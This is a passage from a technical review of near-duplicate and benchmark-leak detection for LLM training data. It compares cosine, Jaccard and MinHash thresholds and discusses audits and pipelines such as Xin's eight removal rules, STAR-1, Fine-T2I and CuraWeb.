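A cosine of 0.9 from one encoder does not mean the same as 0.9 from another. In Cao's test, sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family of encoders scored them between 0.6 and 1. At a threshold of 0.9, all nine encoders would flag the negation, but only the three E5 encoders would flag the polar bear paraphrase.

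Contrastive training partly explains this. In Silcock and colleagues' version, the error is zero for any two different articles with a cosine of 0.8 or less, and a different margin produces a different scale. The benchmark that Cao used also evaluates encoders on how well their scores correlate with human ratings, regardless of the range of those scores. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that even between 0.99 and 1.00, 37.5% of matches were false with the encoder they had picked as the best of four.

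Changing the encoder therefore means choosing the threshold again, and a single encoder may need more than one threshold. In Frias's balanced corpus, the best thresholds for similarly worded pairs and differently worded pairs were typically 0.26 apart.

### Encoders trained to find copies

Since the training pairs determine what counts as similar, a developer can train an encoder on copies instead of paraphrases. Silcock and colleagues did this with NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 front-page articles from American newspapers of 1920 to 1977. Local papers reprinted wire stories, often shortened, and the scanning software added spelling errors. Because a story ran for only a day or so, student assistants could find all the copies by checking every article from four chosen days. Finding every copy, which nobody can do for a web crawl, allows researchers to measure recall as well as precision.

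The copies share little exact wording. The average 3-gram Jaccard similarity between two versions of a story was 30%, and 19% of the pairs did not share a single 10-gram. The researchers scored each method by the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how well the method's groups match the true groups, from about 0 for random grouping to 100 for a perfect match. Their encoder scored 91.5, and adding a second network that read the closest pairs side by side raised this to 93.7. Full n-gram overlap scored 75.0, little better than LSH at 73.7, so hashing errors were not the main problem.

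The lead came from training on newspaper copies. Before that training, the encoder that Silcock and colleagues started from scored 70.0, below n-gram overlap. A general sentence encoder used to find copies without such training may also do worse than n-gram overlap.

Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, built an encoder only for finding copies. It has 536,000 parameters, while many sentence encoders have hundreds of millions, and it reads characters instead of tokens, so a typo changes its output little. To train it, they altered web texts by inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping characters, words and sentences, and labelled each altered version as the same text as the original. RETSim produces one vector for every 512 characters, and users can match these vectors separately or average them.

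On NEWS-COPY, the separate vectors scored 83.1 and the average only 70.4, because one version of a story was often much longer than the other. Zhang and colleagues also tuned MinHash more carefully than Silcock and colleagues had, and it scored 78.3, ahead of two general encoders at 73.0 and 74.2. Their results table omits the encoder trained on newspapers, which is still well ahead at 91.5. On a set of scholarly articles whose versions are of similar length, RETSim's gain over MinHash on clean text was small, with an F1 of 0.935 to 0.945 against 0.921.

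RETSim is unlikely to help with the test prompts. It was trained to treat a text as unchanged when a word is replaced, whatever the word, so its training does not teach it to separate P1 from P2. It was not trained on paraphrases, so it is poorly suited to P4. It is also about 46 times slower than MinHash with LSH on an ordinary processor, and 1.5 times slower on an H100 data-centre graphics card.

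## Choosing a threshold, and what one audit of eight removal rules found

Dataset builders often borrow a threshold from another project, sometimes one that used a different similarity score, and few measure how many wrong removals it causes. Xin measured this for eight removal rules on the same data.

### What 0.8 means on each scale

The table gives the number of scattered words that can be replaced in a text of 100 different words before its similarity to the original drops below 0.8. Each replacement is a word that is new to the text.

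| Score | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Jaccard, word 5-grams | 2 |
| Jaccard, word 3-grams | 3 |
| Containment, word 3-grams | 6 |
| Jaccard, single words | 11 |
| Cosine, raw word counts | 20 |
| Cosine, if the old and new words have an idf of 3 and the rest 1 | 2 |

A builder who switches from 5-gram Jaccard to raw-count cosine and keeps the threshold at 0.8 will match texts as duplicates with ten times as many changed words. Changing only the word weights can eliminate this difference.

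This table has no row for sentence embeddings, because the effect of replacing a word depends on the word and the encoder. Kompaneets (2026), in *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text*, merged sentences in book chapters when their similarity reached a threshold. With the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, nothing merged at 0.80. Xin used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, sampled maths problems that a 0.80 rule would delete, and found that most were different problems from the ones they matched. Part of the difference comes from the material, since competition problems resemble one another more than sentences in a novel do, but the encoders' scales also differ. Unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.14 with Kompaneets's encoder, far below the scores that the E5 encoders gave dissimilar pairs in Cao's test.

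The two kinds of cosine can rank the same texts in opposite orders. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared GSM8K problems with paraphrases and with the versions in GSM-Symbolic, a set that swaps the names and numbers. On raw word counts, the GSM-Symbolic versions tended to be closer to the originals than the paraphrases were. On embeddings from a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the paraphrases were closest. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore mostly flag changed instances when applied to word counts and paraphrases when applied to embeddings. This result favors embeddings more than the tests by Cao and Frias did, but GSM-Symbolic changes several names and numbers at once, while a negation or a reversal like P2 changes a single word.

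### Why precision collapses when duplicates are rare

Precision also depends on how common real duplicates are among the pairs that the filter compares. Suppose a builder checks 10,000 training texts against 100 test questions, which makes a million pairs, and 50 of them are real duplicates. If the filter flags 90% of the duplicates and one in a thousand of the other pairs, it flags 45 real duplicates and about 1,000 wrong pairs. Its precision is then 45/1,045, or about 4%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag at most five of the million pairs.

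In general, if a share *p* of the pairs are duplicates, and the filter has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the non-duplicates, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On a test set of 50 duplicates and 50 unrelated pairs, the same filter has an expected precision of 99.9%. Researchers often build test sets like this because they are easy to label. Yang and colleagues, for example, computed their F1 scores on equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs. Such scores can rank filters, but they do not predict what share of the deletions in a real corpus will be correct.

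Xin's data contain 1,673,514 training items and 1,949 test questions, which make about 3.26 billion pairs. A filter that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce about 3,260 false matches, more than twice the number of items that the best rule in the audit removed. Nearly all of the pairs have nothing in common and score far below any plausible threshold, while the false matches are concentrated in the small group of problems that share a template or topic with a test question. An error rate measured on random pairs is therefore nearly useless, so a threshold has to be tested on similar pairs.

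### Thresholds in use, and the reasons for them

Two more projects from 2026 show how much thresholds vary between encoders. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write machine-checkable proofs in the language Lean, and removed repeated problems at a cosine of 0.75. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) split sentences into separate factual claims and treated two claims as repeats at 0.92 with the encoder BGE-large. The table lists the thresholds for which the developers describe a method or a reason, along with Beam's pair.

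| Project | Measure and model | Job | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leang and colleagues | cosine, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | remove repeats among the easy training problems | 0.75 | a small sweep on held-out data |
| Son and colleagues (ResearchMath-14K) | cosine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | remove repeats among open maths problems | 0.9 | reading of borderline pairs |
| Singh and colleagues | cosine, raw word counts | discard new test questions too close to the original or to each other | 0.85 | convention |
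| Kompaneets | cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | merge sentences that express one idea | 0.70 | a sweep on book chapters and short passages |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Jaccard, 7-character sequences | remove repeats between training samples | 0.95 | no separate reason |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Jaccard, 7-character sequences | remove training samples that match an evaluation | 0.80 | to catch a wider range of possible leaks |

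Beam's two thresholds are the easiest to interpret because they share a scale. Suppose an editor replaces one four-letter word in the middle of a text with another that differs in every letter. This replaces ten seven-character sequences with ten new ones. If no sequence repeats, the two versions reach a similarity of 0.80 once the text has at least 96 characters, but they reach 0.95 only from 396 characters. A 200-character school maths problem with one verb changed this way would therefore stay in the training set alongside the original, but it would be removed if the original were a test question. The higher threshold within the training set suits pairs like P0 and P2, which are worth keeping together there.

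The Reflection team checked incoming samples against one shared collection, so the LSH settings have to suit the lower threshold of 0.80. An index tuned to return pairs at 0.95 would miss many at 0.80. The exact Jaccard check afterwards can apply the 0.95 threshold to training pairs.

Leang and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 is the lowest in the table among those used for deduplication. They wanted to catch problems that differ only in variable names or light rewording, and they describe the sweep as a balance between deleting distinct problems and keeping duplicates, but they report neither error rate. The search may matter more than the threshold here. They split the problems into chunks of 5,000, with 100 problems shared between adjacent chunks, and compared problems only within a chunk. The overlap helps only with copies that sit close together in the file, although they write that it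 prevents duplicates from slipping through the partition. As with the shards in the Olmo 3 pipeline, the search misses most copies that are farther apart. In a randomly ordered pool of 100,000 problems, two copies would share a chunk only about 5% of the time. Sorting the problems so that likely duplicates are close together would help. For the check against benchmarks, they give the embedding threshold only as a symbol, so readers can't tell how strict it was.

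The same team used no threshold when it built a benchmark of altered theorems. For each of 244 test problems, a language model wrote five variants, and the team kept the two least similar to the original according to the same encoder. Ranking works for picking the most different candidates, because it doesn't matter whether the scale starts at 0.1 or 0.6. But ranking doesn't show whether any candidate is a duplicate, so if all five were near-copies, the team would still keep two of them.

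Singh and colleagues give the weakest justification for their threshold. Their method rewrites test questions, keeping the calculation and answer the same, so that developers can test a model on questions it has not memorised. They discard a version if its word-count cosine with the original, or with a version they have already kept, exceeds 0.85. The appendix calls 0.85 a widely recognised cut-off and a conservative one for "modern vector embeddings", but their score counts words and uses no embeddings. The rule still roughly suits their purpose. It would discard P1, P2 and P3, which all have raw-count cosines above 0.85 with P0, and keep the paraphrase P4, which is the kind of question they want to produce. A builder who used the same rule to clean training data would delete the two changed instances and keep P4, which is the leak.

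### Sweeps that count removals but not errors

A sweep tries several thresholds and records what changes. Most published sweeps record how much text each threshold removes, which makes them a limited remedy for borrowed thresholds. The Olmo 3 team's curve of duplicate rate against cosine similarity is one of the few that record something else.

Kompaneets tried five thresholds on book chapters. Merging reduced the number of sentences by an average of 20% at 0.50, 7% at 0.60, 1.5% at 0.70, and zero at 0.80 and 0.90. Kompaneets concluded that natural prose never reaches a similarity of 0.90 and recommended 0.70. That may be reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to count the distinct ideas in a text, but it would be a mistake as advice on deduplication. A novel contains few repeated sentences, so a filter that finds none there could be working perfectly. Nobody checked whether the sentences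 merged at 0.70 meant the same thing.

For each of 16 short passages, a second analysis located the sharpest bend in the curve of sentences remaining at each threshold. The bend lay between 0.55 and 0.75. It tended to come at about 0.60 for passages with a single idea and about 0.75 for passages with several, so no single threshold was best even with a fixed encoder and clean prose. Kompaneets also tried a shortcut that sets the threshold halfway between the average similarity of unrelated sentences and 1. With an average of 0.14, this gives 0.57, well below the typical bend. The shortcut does adjust to the encoder, and would give 0.85 if unrelated texts averaged 0.7.

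Singh and colleagues varied a band of similarity scores instead of a single cut-off. Of the rewritten questions that three reference models all solved, they kept only those whose word-count cosine with the original fell inside the band. Narrowing the band from 0.30–0.70 to 0.45–0.55 shrank the GSM8K set from 498 questions to 199, and the average drop in accuracy across 14 other models, compared with the original questions, grew from 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points. The band removes only questions that all three reference models solved, so narrowing it makes the set harder regardless of what the cosine measures. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that the middle of the scale holds the best test questions. When the team removed all the questions that the three models solved, 111 remained and the drop reached 12 points.

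### Eight rules on sixteen maths corpora

Someone has to read the pairs to find out which deletions are right. Xin did this for data used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. The audit covers 16 open mathematics corpora with 1,673,514 items, but only 1,197,691 different texts, because many problems occur in more than one corpus. The test questions, from six benchmarks, are the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, 500 from a harder set called MATH, and 130 from the American competitions AIME and AMC.

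An existing pipeline compared every item with every question and proposed 21,796 candidate pairs. A pair could qualify through shared wording or through a cosine of at least 0.80, computed by Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on at most 256 tokens of each text. Xin then compared eight rules for deciding which candidates justify a deletion:

- The exact rule requires the two texts to match after the pipeline has evened out capitals, spacing and LaTeX commands.
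- The lexical rule also accepts a 13-gram coverage of at least 0.5 or an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7.
- Five semantic rules accept whatever the lexical rule accepts, plus any pair with a cosine of at least 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98.
- The adjudicated rule accepts exact matches and pairs that an LLM judge labelled "same" or "subsumes", but not those labelled "variant" or "different". The judge had read only some of the pairs. For the rest, the rule requires a Jaccard similarity or 13-gram coverage of at least 0.80, or a cosine of at least 0.95 together with the same final answer.

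### The reviewers' labels and the test prompts

Two reviewers labelled 594 of the candidate pairs without seeing the scores, the name of the corpus, the rules' outputs or each other's labels. They could label a pair equivalent, a solution exposure (the training item reveals the solution but is not the same problem), a changed instance, related but distinct, unrelated, or uncertain. Only the first two labels justify a deletion.

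By these definitions, P1 and P4 are equivalent to P0, while P2 and P3 are changed instances. The judge's labels match, with "same" for P1 and P4 and "variant" for P2 and P3. A builder who follows Spiesberger and colleagues would want P3 deleted and would therefore give every rule in the audit a higher score. It is impossible to say how much higher, because Xin's tables do not separate wrong deletions of changed instances from those of merely related problems.

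The lexical rule would treat P1 and P2 alike because their n-gram scores are identical. It would keep both, since their 3-gram scores are below 0.7. P4 shares no 3-gram with P0 and would reach the judge only if the encoder gave the pair a cosine of 0.80 or more. On Cao's reworded headline, the lowest-scoring encoder barely met that threshold.

The reviewers agreed on 531 of the 594 pairs (89.4%), and a third reading settled the other 63. Because the reviewers disagreed on about one pair in ten, a difference of two or three points between rules means little.

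### Precision and recall of the eight rules

Before anyone labelled the pairs, Xin split them into a calibration part of 448 and a held-out part of 146. The held-out part contains three corpora and a set of test questions that do not occur in the calibration part. In the table, precision excludes pairs that the reviewers marked uncertain, and Xin weighted every pair by the number of candidates it represents.

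| Rule | Calibration precision | Calibration recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 9% | 100% | 7% |
| Lexical | 18% | 26% | 70% | 30% |
| Cosine 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |
| Cosine 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
| Cosine 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| Cosine 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| Cosine 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| Adjudicated | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

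Exact matching made no false matches but missed 93% of the held-out exposure, and the lexical rule missed 70%. So most leaked questions in these corpora had changed too much to be found by searching for shared wording. That may also be why the K2 team's search found mostly close copies.

Xin planned in advance to choose the lowest cosine threshold with at least 90% precision on the calibration pairs, counting every uncertain pair as an error. No threshold met that goal, and the best reached 21%. The adjudicated rule would also have missed it. By the same count, its precision was 81% on the calibration pairs and 94% on the held-out pairs.

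This failure is weaker evidence against cosine similarity than it seems, because each semantic rule includes the lexical rule and so inherits its false matches. The published figures imply that the calibration pairs represent about 235 real matches and that the lexical rule alone brings in 285 false ones. Even with a perfect cosine test added, precision could not have exceeded 235/520, or 45%, so no semantic rule could have met the 90% goal.

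The same arithmetic gives the precision of the pairs that the cosine test adds to the lexical rule:

| Cosine threshold | Calibration | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 9% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 97% |

A cosine of 0.95 reliably indicated a leak on the held-out corpora, but on the calibration corpora, with the same encoder and subject, two out of three pairs with that score were not leaks. These estimates are rough, because at most two labelled pairs represent each combination of corpus, benchmark and score range, and one label can shift them considerably. Still, a builder who had tuned the threshold on one group of corpora would have been badly misled about the other.

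The cosine 0.90 rule was less precise on the calibration data partly because real matches were rarer there, at about 4% of candidates compared with about 11% in the held-out data. This difference alone would have lowered the rule's precision from 67% to about 42%, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate. The rest of the drop, to the 22% that Xin measured, comes from the calibration corpora containing more lookalikes. Judging by their names, two of these corpora are the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which would contain many problems that resemble the test questions without copying them.

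### Wrong deletions among 80 training items

Xin counts a deletion as wrong only if every match of the item is false, so the audit also includes 80 training items, five from each corpus, for which the reviewers labelled every candidate match. These items had only 83 matches, so at least 77 of them had just one, and labelling every match can have made little difference. The table shows what each rule would do to the 80 items and how many items it would delete across all 16 corpora.

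| Rule | Deleted from the sample | Wrong | Unresolved | Deleted from all corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Lexical | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1,021 |
| Cosine 0.80 | 59 | 52 | 2 | 16,067 |
| Cosine 0.85 | 25 | 19 | 1 | 7,701 |
| Cosine 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2,720 |
| Cosine 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,491 |
| Cosine 0.98 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1,106 |
| Adjudicated | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1,314 |

In this sample, the loosest threshold, a cosine of 0.80, made 59 deletions, of which 52 (88%) were wrong and only five were clearly right. The rule at 0.85 made 19 wrong deletions and five right ones. The adjudicated rule, which used a judge, also made five right deletions but no wrong ones.

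Six deletions are weak evidence, however, because a rule that was wrong 39% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes. The adjudicated rule's 98% precision and 98% recall on the held-out pairs are stronger evidence, although they rest on only 146 labels.

Despite the 88% figure, it is unclear whether the loose rules do much harm. The cosine 0.80 rule deletes 16,067 of 1.67 million problems, or less than 1%. If the sampled rate held for all of those deletions, which Xin warns against assuming, about 14,000 good problems would be lost. A builder who cannot afford a judge could reasonably accept the 0.85 rule, which caught 97% of the held-out exposure and deletes under half a percent of the items. The argument against it is that the losses fall on the problems most like the benchmark, which are also the ones a model would need in order to learn that kind of problem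 legitimately. Xin reports that each corpus kept almost the same share of the total under every rule, but that doesn't show which topics or templates thinned out within a corpus.

### What the recall figures leave out

The audit's recall figures count only leaks that the pipeline had already proposed as candidates. This especially inflates the recall of the cosine 0.80 rule, which was 99% to 100%, because Xin also used a cosine of 0.80 as one way to select candidates. The figures omit a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.79 and little shared wording. They also omit a leak beyond the 256th token of a long item, unless enough of its wording matches. The judge never sees these pairs, so it cannot catch them. Labelling a sample of pairs with a cosine between 0.70 and 0.80 would give some idea of how many such paraphrases were missed.

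All the texts are English mathematics problems, where a changed number usually means a changed answer, so duplicates are unusually easy to tell from changed instances. Reviewers would probably disagree more often about history questions or requests for advice, and a judge would have less to base a decision on. Xin also trained no models on the cleaned data, so it is unknown whether the leaks that the lexical rule missed would have raised benchmark scores, or whether losing 14,000 good problems would have made a model worse.

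## Three filters in a row on training prompts

People who build fine-tuning sets, the smaller datasets that teach a trained model how to respond, often pool prompts from many public collections and remove repeats with several similarity filters in sequence. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used n-gram overlap, TF-IDF and sentence embeddings in turn. Their dataset of 1,000 harmful requests, with model-written reasoning and answers, is meant to teach reasoning models to refuse such requests.

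### From 529,816 prompts to 40,961

The team pooled 529,816 requests from 18 public collections and passed them through three filters:

1. N-gram matching removed prompts that shared word sequences. The team set n to 5 or 6 for large or low-quality collections and to 7 or 8 for small or better ones. Against the test set, n was always 8.
2. TF-IDF removed prompts at a cosine threshold of 0.6.
3. Sentence embeddings from the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 removed prompts at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

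Each filter compared the training prompts with one another and with the test set. The TF-IDF and embedding steps used the same threshold for both comparisons, although missing a training prompt that overlaps with the test set usually does more harm than missing a duplicate within the training prompts.

Only 40,961 prompts, or 8%, remained. Neither the 2025 paper nor the main text of the 2026 conference version reports how many prompts each step removed. Those counts would not allow a fair comparison of the filters anyway, because a prompt that all three would delete counts towards whichever runs first. A fair comparison would require running each filter alone on the full pool. CuratorKIT, a toolkit by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), can run exact hashing, MinHash and embeddings in sequence. It keeps better records, saving the count for each stage and a reason for each rejected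 sample. Its example thresholds, 0.85 for MinHash on three-character sequences and 0.92 for embeddings, suggest a narrower definition of a duplicate than STAR-1's.

Many of STAR-1's deletions must have been right, because its pool included PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraSafety along with the datasets they took prompts from, BeaverTails and MaliciousInstruct respectively. Other deletions are harder to judge, because the paper does not define a match in the n-gram step. If one shared 5-gram is enough, any two requests that begin "Can you help me find" are duplicates, whatever the user wants to find.

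### The test prompts in the same chain

The table shows the results of running the test prompts through two versions of such a deduplication chain, with P0 already in the set. One version starts with a 3-gram Jaccard threshold of 0.8. The other starts by deleting any prompt that shares at least one 8-gram with P0, and any n from 5 to 8 would give the same result. Both then apply a cosine threshold of 0.6, using raw word counts because STAR-1's word weights are unknown.

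| Prompt | Should it stay? | 3-gram Jaccard | Raw-count cosine | Jaccard, then cosine | Shared 8-gram, then cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, light edit | no | 0.625 | 0.95 | deleted | deleted |
| P2, "sells" | yes | 0.625 | 0.95 | deleted | deleted |
| P3, new numbers | yes | 0.37 | 0.89 | deleted | deleted |
| P4, paraphrase | no | 0 | 0.38 | stays | stays |
| P5, sentences swapped | no | 0.73 | 1 | deleted | deleted |
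| P6, long page quoting P0 | yes | 0.013 | 0.14 | stays | deleted |

The Jaccard filter deletes nothing, so the cosine filter alone determines which prompts are deleted in that version. It deletes P2 and P3, which should stay, and keeps P4, which should go. None of the other weightings tried on these prompts would keep P2 or delete P4, and only a weight of 3 on both numbers and verbs would keep P3.

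The embedding scores can't be calculated by hand, but in the test by Singh and colleagues, the same encoder placed paraphrases closer to the originals than it placed problems with new names and numbers. At a threshold of 0.7, the last filter would therefore probably delete P4. That would leave only P0, although the six short prompts, P0 to P5, contain three different problems.

The same chain does much better against a test set. If P0 is a test question, the shared 8-gram catches P1, P5 and the quotation in P6, and the embedding filter probably catches P4. The chain would then remove every leak but also two useful problems, a loss many builders would accept.

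The harm from removing a near-duplicate also depends on what the prompts are for. Changing a verb or a number in an arithmetic problem changes the answer the model should learn. If two harmful requests differ only in the target, the model should refuse both, so losing one does little harm.

### What a chain deletes

Each filter compares the training prompts with the same fixed test set, and a prompt is kept only if it passes every filter. The chain therefore deletes every prompt that any one filter would delete on its own, including both real leaks and good prompts flagged by mistake. If three filters wrongly delete 4%, 6% and 8% of the good prompts, together they delete 8% if their mistakes overlap as much as possible and 18% if they don't overlap at all.

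A strict filter does not stop a looser one later in the sequence from deleting prompts that the strict one kept. Xin's semantic rules had the same weakness, since each inherited the lexical rule's false matches. One filter can also make another redundant. Two prompts with a 3-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.8 share nearly all their words, so a cosine filter at 0.6 would catch almost every pair that the Jaccard filter finds. Running the Jaccard filter first then saves computing time but hardly changes the result.

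Within a dataset, the union of what each filter would remove alone only approximates what the filters remove in sequence, because each filter removes texts that later filters would have used for comparison. Suppose prompts X, Y and Z appear in that order in a file. The n-gram filter links X with Y, the embedding filter links Y with Z, and neither links X with Z. If the n-gram filter runs first, it deletes Y, and Z stays because its only match is gone. If the embedding filter runs first, it deletes Z, the n-gram filter then deletes Y, and only X is left.

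The order of filtering and other steps also matters. Models trained on STAR-1 refused some harmless requests, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with similar wording. Its instructions include an example that turns "How to break into a house?" into "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?". The two share a run of five words and have a raw-count cosine of 0.72, so a cosine filter at 0.6 would delete one of them. The team avoided this by writing the variants after deduplication. Adding them raised the rate at which two models answered harmless borderline questions from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The gain may come from having any harmless examples at all, but a builder who pools harmful and harmless prompts before deduplicating will lose many of the pairs with the most similar wording.

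### Which copy stays

Most filters keep whichever copy comes first in the file, so the file's order affects which problems a model trains on. At a threshold of 0.6, the raw-count filter matches P0, P1, P2, P3 and P5 with one another, but not with P4. If P0 comes first, the filter keeps P0 and P4, which are the same problem. If P2 comes first, it keeps P2 and P4, which are different problems.

The STAR-1 paper does not mention which copy of a duplicated prompt the team kept. The choice could have affected the final dataset, because a later step cut 2,368 prompts to 1,000 by repeatedly removing prompts from over-represented sources and harm categories. A request that appears in both BeaverTails and a small collection is more likely to survive that step if the filter keeps the copy from the small collection.

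Before that step, DeepSeek-R1 answered each of the 40,961 prompts, and the team kept only the answers that got full marks from GPT-4o on three criteria, which was about 6% of them. If the team had deduplicated after scoring, two near-identical prompts would have had two chances of a perfect answer instead of one. But DeepSeek-R1 would have had to write 13 times as many answers, so filtering first was sensible.

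A builder can also keep more than one copy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a rule at Tencent for repeated passages in web text. When they read samples, the most frequent repeats were mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while passages with few copies included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. Their rule starts from the formula

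C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

where C is the number of copies in the whole corpus and N sets how hard the rule compresses. With N = 20, it gives 1.9 for a passage with two copies, 6.3 for ten and 4 for fifty. The rule then cuts further for long passages, which are more likely to be copied templates. It replaces numbers with a placeholder before matching, so P3 would count as a copy of P0, but in a group of two both would probably stay.

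### Prompts that share a template

Prompt collections often contain templates because people and language models write prompts by filling in patterns. In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Llama 3 model write 44,800,567 prompts for a dataset to train image generators. Each prompt had a set subject, style and length and one of five structures, such as "a photo of" something. The researchers decided against MinHash because it might delete prompts that shared a template but meant different things. Instead, they used the same encoder as STAR-1 and treated two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8.

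Checking every pair of prompts would have taken about a thousand trillion comparisons. Ma and colleagues instead divided the prompts into 128 groups and compared only within each group, which takes about 8 trillion. They then ran another pass across the groups on the remaining prompts.

Deduplication removed 88% of the prompts, about 39 million, and left 5,555,147. Most of the duplication came from the model that generated the prompts. It often wrote very similar or identical prompts on different graphics cards, and changing the random seed barely helped. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted prompts were exact copies, which a hash would have found with very little compute, or how many were deleted wrongly.

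Their reason for avoiding MinHash is weaker than it looks. "A photo of a red car on a beach" and the same prompt with a bus have a 3-gram Jaccard similarity of only 0.4, so a MinHash filter at 0.8 would normally keep both. A cosine filter on raw word counts would be more likely to remove one, because the pair scores 0.93. A better argument against MinHash is that it would have left too many reworded repeats, because most of these prompts were under 50 words.

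The embedding filter may have deleted prompts with different meanings, since many encoders are poor at distinguishing sentences that differ only in a number or in who does what to whom. Image prompts depend on such details, and Fine-T2I includes prompts about counting and position. Ma and colleagues drew the task types at random with equal probability, yet the finished dataset has 294,259 samples whose only task is counting and 489,039 whose only task is reasoning. Deduplication may have contributed to the gap, but a later check also rejected images with the wrong number of objects, and the published counts do not show how much each step contributed.

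### Accumulated penalties in CuraWeb

Li and colleagues, who built the web dataset CuraWeb at Meituan, used embeddings for the opposite purpose, to delete pages that share a template. After quality filtering, MinHash reduced their 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and an embedding filter reduced those to 6.42 billion. MinHash had missed pages such as salary calculators for each American state, which had the same template but different figures. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of such pages.

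Ma and colleagues expected n-gram matching to delete templated texts, but Li and colleagues found that it left them in. Both can happen, because the score depends on how much of the text the template makes up. CuraWeb is evidence that embeddings may not spare templated texts, and so is SemDeDup, which removed templated pages at strict thresholds.

Li and colleagues replaced the usual cut-off with penalties that add up. They group documents by embedding and go through each group in order. Each document they keep adds a penalty to every later document that resembles it, and they remove a document once its total reaches 10. The largest penalty for one match is 8, so a single match is not enough to remove a document.

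The table shows the penalties and the share of matches that GPT-4o labeled as false. The surviving-copies column follows from the rule if the pipeline handles one document at a time and all pairs in a large group are equally similar.

| Cosine | Penalty | Copies that stay | False matches, single match | False matches, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 2 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
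| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 2 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 2 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 2 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 4 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 5 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The penalties cut the false matches by a quarter to a half, but 22% to 44% of matches were still false. If those rates hold for the 1.55 billion documents that the embedding filter deleted, between 340 and 690 million deletions were wrong.

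This rule keeps a text with one close neighbour and deletes texts with many, so it deletes templated texts most heavily. Suppose P0, P1, P2, P3 and P5 all have embedding cosines of at least 0.95 with one another and arrive in that order. The rule keeps both P0 and P1, which are the same problem, and deletes P2 and P3, which are different problems. This is roughly what a dataset builder wants for salary calculators, but the opposite of what they want for arithmetic problems.

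The pipeline works in batches and first removes near-copies within each batch, using a stricter cut-off whose value is not stated. As printed, the algorithm also penalises the remaining documents in a batch for their similarity to one another. Three pages with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.97 could then each collect 12 points, and if the stricter cut-off is above 0.97, all three would be removed, leaving no copy. The team's code may prevent this, but anyone who reimplements the method should check.

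The share of science and engineering documents fell from 25.1% before the embedding filter to 19.5% after it. This casts doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that the penalties protect technical documents, which naturally share vocabulary. If those shares apply to the whole collection, the filter deleted about 37% of the science and engineering documents and 13% of the rest. Some of the deleted documents may be calculators and reference sheets that the classifier had labelled as science. A later sampling step raised the share to 33.6%, but it could only choose from the remaining documents.

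### Effects on trained models

The best evidence that the choice of filter changes a trained model comes from pretraining on web text. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens after each of four deduplication set-ups. The average score on nine benchmarks was 48.20 with exact hashing and MinHash, and 49.15 when they also removed repeated passages. The lowest and highest scores, 47.83 and 49.22, both came from Bloom filters configured differently, so the settings mattered as much as the method. The differences are small and may partly reflect chance, since the paper gives one score per set-up. By comparison, changing the quality classifier moved the average by more than four points.

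The number of copies to keep also seems to matter. The Tencent team tested its rule on an educational web corpus and on one that contains code, and models trained on the resulting data did best overall among the settings tested. The team also cites earlier tests for the web dataset FineWeb, in which keeping a single copy of each repeated line gave worse results than MinHash alone. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web dataset, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens before and after MinHash deduplication and reports that the benefit varied greatly between languages. Even where it was small, models improved when the developers used the number of duplicates to decide which of the remaining documents to repeat.

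For embeddings, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without their semantic step and found that it performed worse throughout training. They plot the gap but give no figure for it. The text describes the comparison as removing semantic deduplication, but the caption describes it as exact versus semantic deduplication, so it is unclear whether the weaker model's data had been through MinHash. *ManufactuBERT* found no further gain on a test of recognising manufacturing terms after adding D4, a more aggressive pruning method, to SemDeDup.

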